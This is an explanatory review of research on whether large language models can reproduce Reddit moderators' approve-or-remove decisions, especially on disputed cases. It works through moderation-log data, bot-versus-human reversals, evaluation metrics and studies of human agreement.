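# How well large language models match human moderators' decisions, and why they do worse on disputed cases

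## Moderation logs, disputed cases and what counts as a match

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay on an online platform. Facebook and TikTok do it centrally, with automated flagging and contracted staff who apply one set of standards everywhere. Reddit, a discussion site with about 130 million daily users, leaves most of it to volunteers. The site has more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, such as r/socialism and r/conspiracy. Each has its own subject, moderators and rules.

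Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can apply a rule written in ordinary English to a comment. That makes them natural candidates for helping these volunteers, but they may not make the same decisions as the moderators. One way to find out is to give a model cases that moderators have already decided, hide the outcomes, and ask it to decide for itself. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) tested six models this way on 24,000 cases from 24 communities. In half of those cases, the moderators had contradicted one another.

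### How a Reddit community is run

A community's moderators write its rules. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 communities. Some rules, such as a limit on the length of a title, leave little room for argument. But to enforce a rule against trolling, or posting to provoke, a moderator has to guess what the author intended. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, cite earlier work that found some norms across the whole site, some shared by groups of communities, and some in only a single community.

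Moderators of large communities cannot read everything posted, so Reddit gathers doubtful items into a moderation queue. The queue holds posts and comments that users have reported, Reddit's spam detection has flagged, or AutoModerator, a rule-based bot, has caught. Moderators can remove an item or approve it, which leaves it up or puts it back. They can also do this in the ordinary discussion threads.

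Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 Reddit moderators, and all but four used the queue. Most said they regularly left it mid-review to read the surrounding conversation, look up the author's history or see what other moderators had already done about the item. Moderators also work at different hours, and two can act on the same item unaware of each other. Reddit has added indicators of who else is active in the queue to make this rarer. Some opposite decisions in a log may therefore come from poor coordination rather than disagreement.

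AutoModerator acts on words, patterns and simple conditions that each community's moderators set, and it can flag an item for review or remove it. It cannot account for how a word is used in a sentence. Alipour and colleagues report a case in which a filter on transgender topics matched the letters "tren" and AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched".

Reddit now intends to give this work to language models. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) describes a set of tools that will eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions. Moderators choose which rules Rules Hub enforces and, Social Media Today reports, whether violating content is queued, filtered or removed. Moderators from about 700 communities tried it first. In August 2026, Android Authority reported that Reddit did not yet consider it ready to replace existing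 systems in larger or more complicated communities. In September, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), Reddit began opening it to communities that then had no AutoModerator configuration. The logs in *The Gray Area* end in 2022, so the bots in them predate these tools.

### What the log records

Whenever a moderator or a moderating bot uses one of Reddit's built-in functions, Reddit adds an entry to the community's moderation log. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, found 64 types of action in the logs of 126 communities, from approving a comment to banning a user or rewriting a rule. Nobody can edit the entries, and only the community's moderators can read them. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, adds that the log covers the last 90 days and that each entry lists the moderator, the user or content affected,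 and the reason for a sanction.

For researchers, the valuable part of a moderation log is its record of approvals. Anyone can see that a comment was removed, because the word "removed" replaces its text, but an approved comment usually looks the same as one no moderator reviewed. Researchers without a log have therefore had to compare removed comments with whatever was still online, and Samory showed that this comparison is misleading. In 49 communities with public logs, approved comments resembled removed comments more closely than they resembled unreviewed ones. Classifiers trained to distinguish removed comments from those still online would have removed over half of the comments that moderators approved.

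Researchers could study those logs because of a grassroots transparency initiative. A community that joins invites an account called publicmodlogs as a moderator with read-only permissions, and this bot republishes the log at a public link. Alipour, Samory and colleagues used the same source. They kept only approvals and removals of comments and posts from the 24 communities with the most data, which came to 4.3 million actions over five years. They discarded everything after 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, in case language models had begun to change how people moderate.

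Communities that publish their moderation logs are not typical. Li and colleagues noted that the publicmodlogs communities in their data leaned towards the niche subjects of cryptocurrency, adult content and strong opposition to censorship. To offset this, they wrote to the moderators of 400 randomly chosen communities and obtained logs from 42. Alipour and colleagues did not add communities in this way, and they describe their sample as mainly political and controversial. It is uncertain how far their results apply to a quiet hobby forum. New logs may also become harder to collect because, according to Releasebot, Reddit will end the remaining public access to its programming interface in March 2027.

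### Cases and disputes

A log lists single actions, and several of them can concern the same comment. Alipour and colleagues therefore group the entries into cases, each consisting of one comment or post and every approval and removal moderators made on it. A case is disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions. If one moderator removes a comment and later restores it, and nobody else acts on it, the case is not disputed. They call the disputed cases the "gray area" and found that about one case in seven belongs to it.

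They illustrate the idea with one comment. AutoModerator removes it because of a word filter, and a human moderator restores it. A second human moderator then removes it again, and it stays down.

Whether any of the moderators was a bot supplies the other dividing line, which makes four groups:

| Group | Label in *The Gray Area* | Did moderators contradict one another? | Was a bot involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
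| Human-only dispute | gray-human | yes | no |
| Dispute with a bot | gray-bot | yes | yes |
| Undisputed, humans only | undisputed-human | no | no |
| Undisputed, with a bot | undisputed-bot | no | yes |

The comment in the illustration counts as a dispute with a bot, even though two people also disagreed about it. Disputes with bots therefore include both simple corrections of a keyword filter and real differences of judgement. Samory found the same mixture in 2021 in a preliminary look at comments that had received contrasting actions. Humans had overruled a bot's decision on some of them, and others were borderline cases of what their community allowed. The study discarded them all to avoid ambiguity.

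The grouping also depends on recognising the bots. Alipour and colleagues flagged accounts whose names contained strings such as "auto", "bot" or "modlogs", which gave 67 bots and 783 humans. Li and colleagues had also inspected any account with more than 3,000 actions in a day and asked the moderators about doubtful ones. A script running under an ordinary name would be counted as a person in the 2026 data, and a moderator's correction of it would look like a dispute between two people.

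"Undisputed" means only that nobody contradicted the decision. In some of these cases, only one moderator or only a bot may have checked the comment.

### How researchers test a model

Scoring a model requires a correct answer, but the moderators in a disputed case gave two different ones. Alipour and colleagues use the final action, the last approval or removal, as the correct answer because that decision persisted on the platform. In their illustration, the final action was to remove the comment, so a model output of "approve" counts as an error even though one of the two moderators approved it.

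In disputed cases where two moderators acted once each, one moderator matches the final action and the other does not, so their entries match it exactly half the time. A model that matched it in 90 per cent of these cases would be very good at predicting the final action, which is not quite the same as judging like a typical moderator.

The researchers drew 1,000 cases from each community, 500 disputed and 500 undisputed, and split each half evenly between final approvals and final removals. They gave the model the community's name, description and rules, along with the comment under review, and asked whether the comment should stay. They did not include the surrounding thread, the author's history or the earlier actions in the case, which most moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey leave the queue to look up. A small program then extracted the decision from the model's reply,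 marking replies that gave both answers as conflicting and those with no recognisable decision as unknown. Where a model's settings allowed it, the researchers switched off random variation in its answers.

A zero-shot prompt contains instructions but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds a few examples, such as six earlier comments with the moderators' decision on each. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's internal weights. It trains the model further on examples, perhaps thousands of a community's past decisions, so that its answers fit them better.

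Alipour and colleagues call their method "in-context learning". The term covers any steering through the prompt, though many readers will take it to imply worked examples. Their description of their eleven prompt templates mentions none, so the test is best read as zero-shot, meaning the models had the community's rules but no earlier decisions as examples. Some templates asked for different forms of answer, such as a bare choice, an open justification or a structured record. Others leaned gently towards one action, or told the model to act as an experienced moderator or a generic annotator. The researchers separately fine-tuned one model, the older and much smaller RoBERTa-large, to estimate how much a comment's text reveals about the decision.

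### Accuracy, recall and macro-F1

Suppose that a model judges 100 cases, of which 50 ended in removal and 50 in approval. The counts here are invented.

| | Model answers "remove" | Model answers "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Final action: remove | 15 | 35 |
| Final action: approve | 5 | 45 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the model matched the final action, here (15 + 45) / 100, or 0.60. This overall figure doesn't show that the model matched approvals far more often than removals. Recall for removals is the share of removed comments that the model also removed, 15 of 50, or 0.30. Recall for approvals is 45 of 50, or 0.90. Precision is the share of the model's removals, or of its approvals, that match the moderators' decisions. The moderators removed 15 of the 20 comments the model would remove, a precision of 0.75, and approved 45 of the 80 it would approve, a precision of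 0.56.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.43 for removals and 0.69 for approvals. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.56. Both classes count equally, however many cases each contains, so a model gains little by getting only the more common answer right.

If moderators approved half the cases and removed the other half, a coin toss would have an accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 0.5. A model that approved everything would also have an accuracy of 0.5, but its F1 would be 0.67 for approvals and zero for removals, giving a macro-F1 of 0.33. A model can have a macro-F1 somewhat below 0.5 and still match the moderators more often than chance. For example, if it approved 48 of the 50 comments that moderators approved and removed 6 of the 50 that they removed, its accuracy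 would be 0.54 and its macro-F1 0.44.

The even split in *The Gray Area* holds for the disputed cases as a whole and for the undisputed cases as a whole, but the sampling does not guarantee it within each of the four groups for which Alipour and colleagues report scores. In a group where nine in ten cases ended in approval, a coin toss would have a macro-F1 of about 0.40, so 0.5 is only a rough guide to how well guessing would score within a group.

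## What the logs show about disputed cases

The logs used in *The Gray Area* record 4,272,178 approvals and removals of about 3.7 million comments and posts. Human moderators took 55.9 per cent of these actions and bots took the rest. Before testing any language model, Alipour and colleagues used all the logs to find out how often moderators contradict one another, who makes the final decision, and what the disputed comments are about.

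### How common disputes are

Disputed cases contain 578,251 of the actions, or 13.54 per cent. The figure of one case in seven comes from this percentage, which measures actions rather than cases. A dispute takes at least two actions, so there can be at most about 289,000 disputes, or roughly 8 per cent of the 3.7 million comments and posts (one case in thirteen). Alipour and colleagues still give the figure as one case in seven in the abstract published in May 2026.

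Either way, the rate covers only content that a moderator or bot acted on, and most comments receive no such action. Li and colleagues counted an average of 0.06 human actions per comment in the 126 communities they studied.

The logs contain 4.27 million actions on 3.7 million comments and posts, so more than four in five cases must consist of a single action. The dispute rate therefore depends on how often a second moderator happens to reach a case, and it does not measure how often two moderators would disagree if both had to decide.

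The choice of communities may also have raised it. Alipour and colleagues needed at least 250 disputes ending in approval and 250 ending in removal from each community, so one whose moderators seldom contradict each other could qualify only if it was very busy.

### Who has the last word

The researchers sorted the disputes by who acted first and who acted last.

| First to act | Last to act | Share of disputes |
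|---|---|---|
| bot | human | 87.00% |
| human | human | 7.79% |
| bot | bot | 4.47% |
| human | bot | 0.73% |

Nearly nine in ten disputes begin with a bot's action and end with a human's. In 93.46 per cent of those, the bot removed the comment and the next action was a human approving it. This pattern accounts for about 81 per cent of all disputes. Disputes that ended with a bot's action appeared, on manual inspection, to come from faults in how moderators had configured their bots, and the researchers left them out of their later analyses.

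Disputes that a human began tend to run in the opposite order. In 68.67 per cent of them, the first action was an approval and the stricter decision, a removal, came later. An approval can come first because moderators also use it to dismiss users' reports about a comment that is still online. The percentage is weak evidence that humans are readier than bots to reinstate content, as Alipour and colleagues suggest, because the log contains no earlier removal for these approvals to undo.

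### How many disputes involve a bot

According to the table, a bot acted first or last in at least 92 per cent of disputes. But Alipour and colleagues write that 53.86 per cent of disputed cases (311,465 of 578,251) involve only human moderators and that the other 46.14 per cent include a bot. Their abstract likewise says that automated decisions played a part in almost half of all disputes.

The two statements cannot both be true if they count cases. A human-only dispute begins and ends with a human, so human-only disputes can make up no more than 7.79 per cent of the total. The numbers could still be right as counts of actions, but only if human-only disputes averaged about 28 actions each, which is hard to believe when moderators can only approve or remove a comment.

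A simpler explanation is that the 53.86 per cent may be humans' share of all actions taken in disputes. If every dispute had exactly two actions, a dispute between a bot and a human would add one action to each side, and a dispute between two humans would add two to the human side. Adding up the four rows of the table this way gives humans 52 per cent of the actions and bots 48 per cent. The human share would rise to 53.86 per cent if a human added a third action in a modest number of disputes.

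Alipour and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and the published abstract keeps "almost half". But in their discussion they write that bots produce 87 per cent of the gray area, which agrees with the table. The table is more reliable because it follows directly from the order of entries in the log, and it shows that almost all disputes involve a bot.

### Corrections and disagreements

Many of the removals that humans reversed came from crude word filters. AutoModerator removed one comment about maintaining a body-fat percentage until spring because it contained "europoor", a joking name for a European that was on the community's list of racist terms. The removal triggered by "tren" inside "entrenched" was the same kind of mistake. Restoring these comments takes little judgement. However, *ModSandbox* (2023), a study based on surveys and interviews with Reddit moderators who use AutoModerator,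 reports that they spend a lot of time checking that such rules work as intended.

Other reversals were routine approvals rather than corrections of mistakes. Some communities hold back nearly everything until a person has looked at it. In one community that Li and colleagues studied, AutoModerator removed about 90% of submitted comments, and the moderators then screened the removed comments by hand. One of the disputed texts in *The Gray Area* is a bot's announcement that its community was spam-filtering all comments by default. The moderators did this in response to "Anti-Evil Operations", an account through which Reddit staff intervene in communities. In such communities, every comment that the moderators approve enters the log as a human overruling a bot, although the bot did what the moderators had set it up to do.

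Moderators also act on whole threads at once. Alipour and colleagues found that almost 40 per cent of the comments were in the log because the entire conversation was under review. If a moderator removed all the comments in a heated thread for a while and a colleague later restored them, each comment would count as a separate dispute, even if neither moderator had read it.

Alipour and colleagues call the dominant pattern "overmoderation by bots", and the keyword errors support that description. The direction of the reversals is weaker evidence, because most of what bots do is remove things. Among disputes that a bot began, 95.49 per cent opened with a removal. In the logs of Li and colleagues, removals made up 97 per cent of the bots' approvals and removals, while humans approved about as often as they removed. A moderator who reverses a bot's decision will therefore nearly always be approving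 something, whether or not the bot is accurate.

A better measure would be the share of bot removals that humans reverse, and the log allows a rough estimate of its upper limit. If there were at most 289,000 disputes, humans directly reversed at most 235,000 bot removals. The bots took about 1.88 million actions altogether, so humans reversed at most about one in eight. This differs from the bots' error rate because some reversals were planned and humans may not have checked the removals that stood.

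Moderators let some bad removals stand. In political communities, they had set up blunt filters for words such as "idiot" and "insane", and AutoModerator removed a comment from a user who was only describing himself as scrolling "like an idiot". Moderators rarely reversed such removals, and only 15 per cent of hate-speech cases in those communities were disputed. In gaming communities such as r/KotakuInAction, 61 per cent of cases under rules about permitted content were disputed, which Alipour and colleagues attribute to ineffective keyword filters. A poor filter produces many disputes only if moderators check its removals.

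Newer tools may change this pattern. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes Rules Hub as judging whether a comment violates the intent of a rule. This should prevent errors like the one involving "entrenched", but it could also introduce errors that are harder for a moderator to spot.

Disagreement between people looks rare once disputes between bots and humans are set aside. The 7.79 per cent of disputes that began and ended with a human come to at most 22,500 cases, or about six in every thousand in the log. Some of those will be thread-wide actions or failures of coordination. But some disputes with bots also include two people who disagreed. Alipour and colleagues do not report how many, so the number of real differences of judgement between moderators is unknown.

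### Whether senior moderators overrule junior ones

When two human moderators contradict each other, the one who acts second might know the community better. To check this, Alipour and colleagues used archived web pages and lists compiled by Reddit users to find out when moderators had joined their teams. They found dates for 465 of the 783 human moderators, and measured experience as the number of days between joining the team and taking the action.

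They then compared 11,587 pairs of opposite actions by two people on the same comment or post. The moderator who reversed the decision was on average 51 days more senior than the one who had made it (95 per cent interval 37 to 65 days). They conclude that experts often settle disputes by correcting less experienced colleagues, which they call a "hierarchy of competence".

The difference is statistically clear but very small. A 95 per cent interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, so a margin of 14 days implies a standard error of about 7 days. Multiplying that by the square root of 11,587, which is about 108, gives a standard deviation of roughly 770 days for the individual gaps. The average advantage of 51 days is therefore about 0.07 standard deviations. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the more senior moderator would be the one overruling in about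 53 pairs out of 100.

Even the interval may be too narrow, because a few people do most of the work in many moderation teams. Li and colleagues found that a single moderator did 72 per cent of all moderation in one news community. The same two colleagues could supply hundreds of the 11,587 pairs, which would be much weaker evidence about seniority in general than hundreds of pairs from many people.

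Acting second does not show that a moderator was right either. Moderators who have served longer may have better judgement, but they may also have more confidence or standing to overrule a newcomer. The log records the order of the decisions but does not independently measure their quality.

### What the disputes are about

Moderators and bots can attach a reason to an action, and these reasons are one way to see what the comments were about. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a reason that Alipour and colleagues could interpret. The researchers grouped the roughly 29,000 different wordings of these reasons by similarity into 472 clusters, then assigned the clusters by hand to rule categories. "Racial slur", for example, went under hate speech. They set aside comments that were logged only because of a review of the whole thread.

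Trolling accounts for almost 10 per cent of disputed cases and 5 per cent of undisputed ones. Hate speech (9 per cent of disputed cases), brigading (8 per cent), harassment (7 per cent) and doxxing also make up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. Brigading is when users of one community move into another to manipulate its discussions, and doxxing is publishing someone's private details. Suicide makes up 1.5 per cent of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones. Formatting rules account for a larger share of undisputed cases (about 11 per cent) than of disputed ones, and moderators seldom disagreed about spam or bare links.

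Alipour and colleagues suggest that disputes arise where a moderator needs context or has to interpret what someone meant. That is plausible for trolling and brigading, since a friendly question and a provocation can have the same wording. It also explains why a character limit leads to so few disputes.

But the reason attached to a case is only an allegation, often made by a keyword filter. The comment containing "europoor" counts as hate speech because it matched a list of racist terms, and the moderator who restored it probably saw easily that it was harmless. The excess of hate speech among disputed cases may therefore come partly from filters that flag harmless comments for containing sensitive words. Separating these errors from real disagreement would require a breakdown of disputes between humans only, but the published one also includes disputes involving bots. Disputes over spam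 may be rare because spam filters are accurate, as Alipour and colleagues propose, or because moderators don't bother to check what the filters catch.

The percentages are also easy to mistake for the chance that a case will be disputed. If 8 per cent of all cases were disputed, and trolling made up 10 per cent of the disputed cases and 5 per cent of the rest, then about 15 per cent of trolling cases would be disputed. That is nearly double the overall rate, but moderators would still leave the first decision alone in about 85 per cent of trolling cases.

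Since most comments had no usable reason, the researchers also analysed the disputed comments with a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content. An ordinary topic model would mostly have grouped the comments by community, because people in r/socialism and people in a chess forum use different words. To prevent this, the researchers trained two neural networks against each other. One condensed each comment into 128 numbers, and the other predicted the comment's community from those numbers. The first was trained to preserve the topic while making those predictions fail. This removed most, but not all, of the information about the community. A classifier could identify the community 36 per cent of the time from the original representation and 11 per cent from the condensed one, against 4 per cent by chance.

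This produced 116 topics, which the researchers combined by hand into seven themes:

- borderline content, such as low-effort jokes, advertisements and personal attacks
- politics, economics and current events
- the community's own subject
- complaints about moderators, rules or Reddit itself
- attempts by ordinary users to calm a quarrel or call out bad behaviour
- messages posted by bots
- notices left by moderation, such as "Removed by Reddit"

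The last theme points to a fault in the data. For some cases, the recorded text is the notice that replaced the comment, so neither a person nor a language model could judge the original from it.

Alipour and colleagues emphasize the complaints, which they interpret as tension over how communities are governed. They do not report how large each theme is, or how common the same themes are in undisputed cases. In Samory's earlier study of public logs, arguments about moderation made up 11 per cent of approved comments, even though Samory had discarded every comment with contrasting actions. Communities that publish their logs are openly concerned with moderators' power, so complaints about moderators may be common throughout those logs, not just in disputed cases.

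### Limits of the logs

The 24 communities are mainly political or controversial, and they differ greatly in size. In the data Samory collected from the same source, the log of r/conspiracy was 100 times as large as that of r/neutralnews. Percentages calculated over all 4.3 million actions therefore mainly reflect the busiest communities. If just one of these filtered every comment for later review, it could noticeably raise the share of disputes in which a human reverses a bot's decision.

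Alipour and colleagues identified bots from account names alone, so their list may be incomplete. Samory had also looked for accounts whose actions came less than a second apart, and checked the results by hand. Alipour and colleagues attribute 44.1 per cent of approvals and removals to bots, compared with about 62 per cent in the logs of Li and colleagues. The two sets of communities differ, so this doesn't prove that Alipour and colleagues missed any bots. If they did, the error would mostly affect the human-only disputes, which are so few that a handful of busy bots could account for a noticeable share.

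A user may edit a comment between two moderators' decisions. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan describe a separate queue for recently edited content in Reddit's older interface. If one moderator removes a comment for an insult, the user deletes the insult, and a second moderator then approves the comment, the log contains two opposite actions, although both moderators may have applied the rule in the same way.

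Li and colleagues point out that logs also leave out moderators' messages with users and discussions within the team. After an author appeals, a different moderator may restore the comment with the whole team's agreement, including that of the moderator who removed it. In the log, this looks the same as one moderator overruling another. If two moderators disagree but settle the matter before either acts, the log shows a single, undisputed decision.

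## How often people agree with one another

Most cases in a moderation log get only one review, so researchers who want to know how often moderators would disagree have to give the same comments to several of them and record each decision separately. The rate of disagreement also gives an idea of how well a language model could do at best, since no single answer can match two moderators who made opposite decisions.

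### Moderators judging the same comments

When Koshy, Choi and colleagues wrote *Venire* (2024), they knew of only two studies that had directly measured how often moderators agree with one another. In both, moderators reviewed past comments from a large Reddit community.

Lucas, Alm and Bailey (2019), in *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse*, worked with Reddit's science community, which moderates its discussions to keep the scientific content at a high standard. According to Koshy and colleagues in *Venire*, the two moderators disagreed on 23 per cent of the 222 comments that received two judgements. Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, was 0.46:

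kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The moderators agreed on 77 per cent of comments, with a kappa of 0.46. Together these figures imply a chance agreement of about 57 per cent, as expected if one verdict made up roughly seven in ten of all judgements. The moderators therefore achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance.

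In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorting tweets into three categories of hate speech reached a kappa of 0.50, which is typical of this kind of work. The same annotators had an average kappa of only 0.25 for scams, although they gave the same answer more than 97 per cent of the time. Scams are rare, so annotators can agree on most tweets simply by not flagging them, and kappa discounts agreement expected by chance.

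The other study took place on r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, asked four of its 19 moderators to review 134 comments, with two moderators judging each one. They saw the comment, the comment it replied to and the original post, and said which rule it broke, if any. They disagreed on 14 per cent of the comments. (*Venire* gives this figure as 13 per cent in one place and 16 in another.)

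Because the samples are small, the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 20 per cent on r/ChangeMyView and from 17 to 29 per cent in the science community. Koshy and colleagues also chose their comments to cover many different outcomes, such as comments that users reported under one rule and moderators removed under another, so their figure is not an average for everything moderators see.

They also cite a much more favourable result from Slashdot, a technology news site where moderators review each other's decisions. Reviewers called 92 per cent of decisions fair. But a reviewer can call a decision fair even if they would have made the opposite one, so this figure is weak evidence of how often two people would independently make the same decision.

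Both Reddit studies also compared the moderators' new judgements with what had really happened to each comment. The judgements differed from the real outcome 28 per cent of the time in the science community and 26 per cent on r/ChangeMyView. (*Venire* appears to have swapped the sample sizes for these two figures. It attaches 134 comments to the science study and 798 comments with 1,020 judgements to r/ChangeMyView. But 798 comments, of which 222 received a second judgement, make exactly 1,020.)

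On r/ChangeMyView, moderators matched one another much better than they matched the recorded decisions. If the record were just one more moderator's opinion, the two rates should be about the same. They may differ partly because the record reflects more than a reading of the rules. For example, when users report someone for misusing the community's points system, moderators tend to give a warning first and leave the comment up. A moderator who correctly says that such a comment breaks the rule will disagree with the record. The sample also included 20 comments that no user had reported and no moderator had removed, and some may have stayed up only because no moderator read them.

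Ordinary users of r/ChangeMyView who judged the same comments disagreed with one another 28 per cent of the time, twice as often as the moderators did. They disagreed with the real outcomes 30 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the moderators' 26 per cent. Being a moderator seems to have helped people agree with other moderators without helping them much to predict the logged decisions. Koshy and colleagues regard their moderator survey as a qualitative pilot and put little weight on these differences. Still, a model tested on a moderation log is scored on how often it matches recorded outcomes, so the fairest human comparison is the 72 to 74 per cent that moderators matched in these two studies, rather than the 77 to 86 per cent of the time they agreed with each other.

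The rate at which moderators agree with one another isn't a strict upper limit on how well a model can match their decisions. A model could learn that a community warns first for certain offences, and so predict the moderation log better than a moderator who only considers whether a comment breaks a rule.

The studies also suggest that many cases are undisputed only because nobody checked them. Disputes that began and ended with a human decision make up at most six in every thousand cases in the logs used for *The Gray Area*. When researchers had a second moderator review comments, the two moderators disagreed on between one in seven and one in four. These comments may have been harder than average, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Comparing disputed with undisputed cases therefore probably understates the difference between them, because the undisputed group includes many cases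 on which moderators would disagree.

### Why a split limits everyone's score

r/ChangeMyView forbids rudeness towards other users. In one borderline case that Koshy and colleagues used in *Venire* to train paid online workers, a commenter called another user's statements "pretty misogynistic". The moderators left it up. According to the training notes, one could call the word hostile, but the commenter was describing the statements rather than the person who made them.

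Suppose that 70 per cent of a moderation team would approve a comment and 30 per cent would remove it. The probability that two moderators picked at random both approve it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability that both remove it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58 per cent of the time. Even a model that predicted the team's split exactly could match a randomly chosen moderator at most 70 per cent of the time, by answering "approve".

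| Share of the team on the majority side | Chance that two moderators agree | Best possible match with one moderator |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

A perfect predictor does somewhat better than a human colleague, because it always gives the majority's answer and a colleague sometimes doesn't.

By the same reasoning, the rate at which moderators disagree limits how well any predictor can match them across a whole set of comments. If two moderators agree 86 per cent of the time, as on r/ChangeMyView, a perfect predictor would match a single moderator between 86 and 92 per cent of the time. The figure is 86 per cent if all the disagreement comes from comments that split the team in half, and 92 per cent if every comment splits the team in the same proportion. For the science community, where moderators agreed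 77 per cent of the time, the range is 77 to 87 per cent.

The limit is lower for comments that one moderator has removed and another has approved, because their disagreement suggests that the whole team is divided. How much lower depends on how support for removal varies from comment to comment. If every level of support is equally likely before anyone looks at a comment, one decision each way makes levels near 50 per cent more likely. A third and a fourth moderator would then agree 60 per cent of the time on average, and a perfect predictor would match the third 69 per cent of the time. That assumption exaggerates how divided moderators are. Under a more realistic one, in which teams are close to unanimous on most comments and any two moderators agree 86 per cent of the time, the figures rise to about 65 and 73 per cent.

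These limits apply to disagreements between people, but in most disputes in *The Gray Area*, a human reversed a bot's removal. Almost any moderator would restore a comment that a filter removed for containing the word "entrenched", so the best possible score on such cases could be close to 100 per cent. Disputed cases therefore have no single limit. Alipour and colleagues did not ask other moderators to judge these cases, so their benchmark has no human score to compare with the models' scores.

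### Clear and ambiguous texts

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared people and current models in a related field, the labelling of political texts. They drew 100 texts at random from each of 14 published political science studies. The texts ranged from parliamentary speeches to the conditions attached to World Bank loans. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacked an opponent.

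The three authors, all doctoral students, each labelled every text without discussing it. Thirteen language models did the same with identical written instructions. The oldest was Mistral 7B, from May 2024, and the newest was GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Their agreement with one another ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. Every model except Mistral 7B agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and these models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the researchers averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

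To see where the disagreements lay, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one of the three humans and compared the other two. They counted a text as clear if those two gave it the same label and ambiguous if they didn't. They then checked how often each model matched the human they had set aside, and repeated this for each of the three. The table shows the average over all 13 models. The human figures for clear texts are calculated from the agreement rates that Nakamura and colleagues published for each study.

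| Who is compared with the held-out human | Clear texts | Ambiguous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Models, seven more reliable studies | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Another human, seven more reliable studies | about 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Models, seven less reliable studies | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Another human, seven less reliable studies | about 0.81 | 0.50 |

On clear texts, the average model did about as well as a person, or slightly worse. Humans scored 0.50 on ambiguous texts by definition. The two remaining humans gave opposite labels, so exactly one of them matched the third, and picking one at random gives a match half the time.

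The models' score of 0.66 on ambiguous texts means that they sided with the majority of three people about two times in three. When two people split on a yes-or-no question, the third person's answer always creates a two-to-one majority, so matching the third person means matching the majority. A model that always did so would have scored 1.00.

This doesn't show that models are better than people on hard texts, because the method selects texts on which the humans disagreed, which guarantees a poor score for the humans but not for the models. Nakamura and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which they selected texts by how much the models agreed. From each of two studies, they took the ten texts with the most agreement and the ten with the least, and gave them to specialists with doctorates in political science.

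The specialists agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on the texts where models agreed and 60 per cent where models split. The three authors' agreement with one another also fell from 93 to 60 per cent, and agreement between models and authors fell from 96 to 58 per cent. The sample was only five specialists and 40 texts, but expertise did not make the hard texts easier to agree on, and models were not especially weak on them.

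Some of the disagreement came from vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, their own alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, although two of the smallest got worse. Better rules can therefore raise a limit set by human disagreement. Reddit communities may also have room to improve their rules. On r/ChangeMyView, users who had just read the rules matched the moderators' decisions only slightly better, which led Koshy and colleagues to suspect that the rules have no single clear interpretation.

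All of these were annotation tasks, in which people label texts for research. The political coders worked only from written instructions, which the models also received, whereas the moderators behind a moderation log also know their community's history, its regular troublemakers and whatever the team has agreed in private. The study therefore shows that recent models can perform as well as people who work from the same written guidance, but not whether they can perform as well as people who know much more than the guidance contains. On the other hand, the three coders had no training or practice rounds, and a trained team would probably have agreed more, according to the paper.

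Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers should not automatically assume the human is right when a human and a model disagree. This is harder to accept in moderation, because moderators have the authority to decide.

### Whether the final action is the correct answer

Alipour and colleagues treat the final moderation action as the correct answer because it determines what happens to the comment. A political scientist who mislabels a speech makes an error but leaves the speech unchanged, whereas a moderator's decision to remove a comment affects its author and everyone who read the thread, even if other moderators disagree.

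A model should arguably be judged by the final decision, because a reversal can be a community correcting itself. The moderator who acts second may know that a colleague decided otherwise, and may have heard an appeal from the author or discussed the case with the team. Moderation teams usually set their policies together, and Koshy and colleagues describe in *Venire* how moderators consult one another when they are unsure. Alipour and colleagues say that disputes also help communities set precedents and reshape their norms.

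A final action is usually one person's decision, which weakens this argument. Teams agree on policy, but *Venire* stresses that individual moderators apply it because teams lack the time to decide cases together. An action may be the last one only because no third moderator happened to look at the case. The average lead of 51 days in seniority is too small to show who was right.

When two moderators disagree about a case, exactly one of them has decided as most of the team would have. If the last to act is no more likely than the other to be that person, the final action will match the majority only half the time. In the other half, a model would be marked wrong for giving the majority's answer. The final action should match the majority more often if reversals usually follow a discussion, but we can't tell from the log how much more often.

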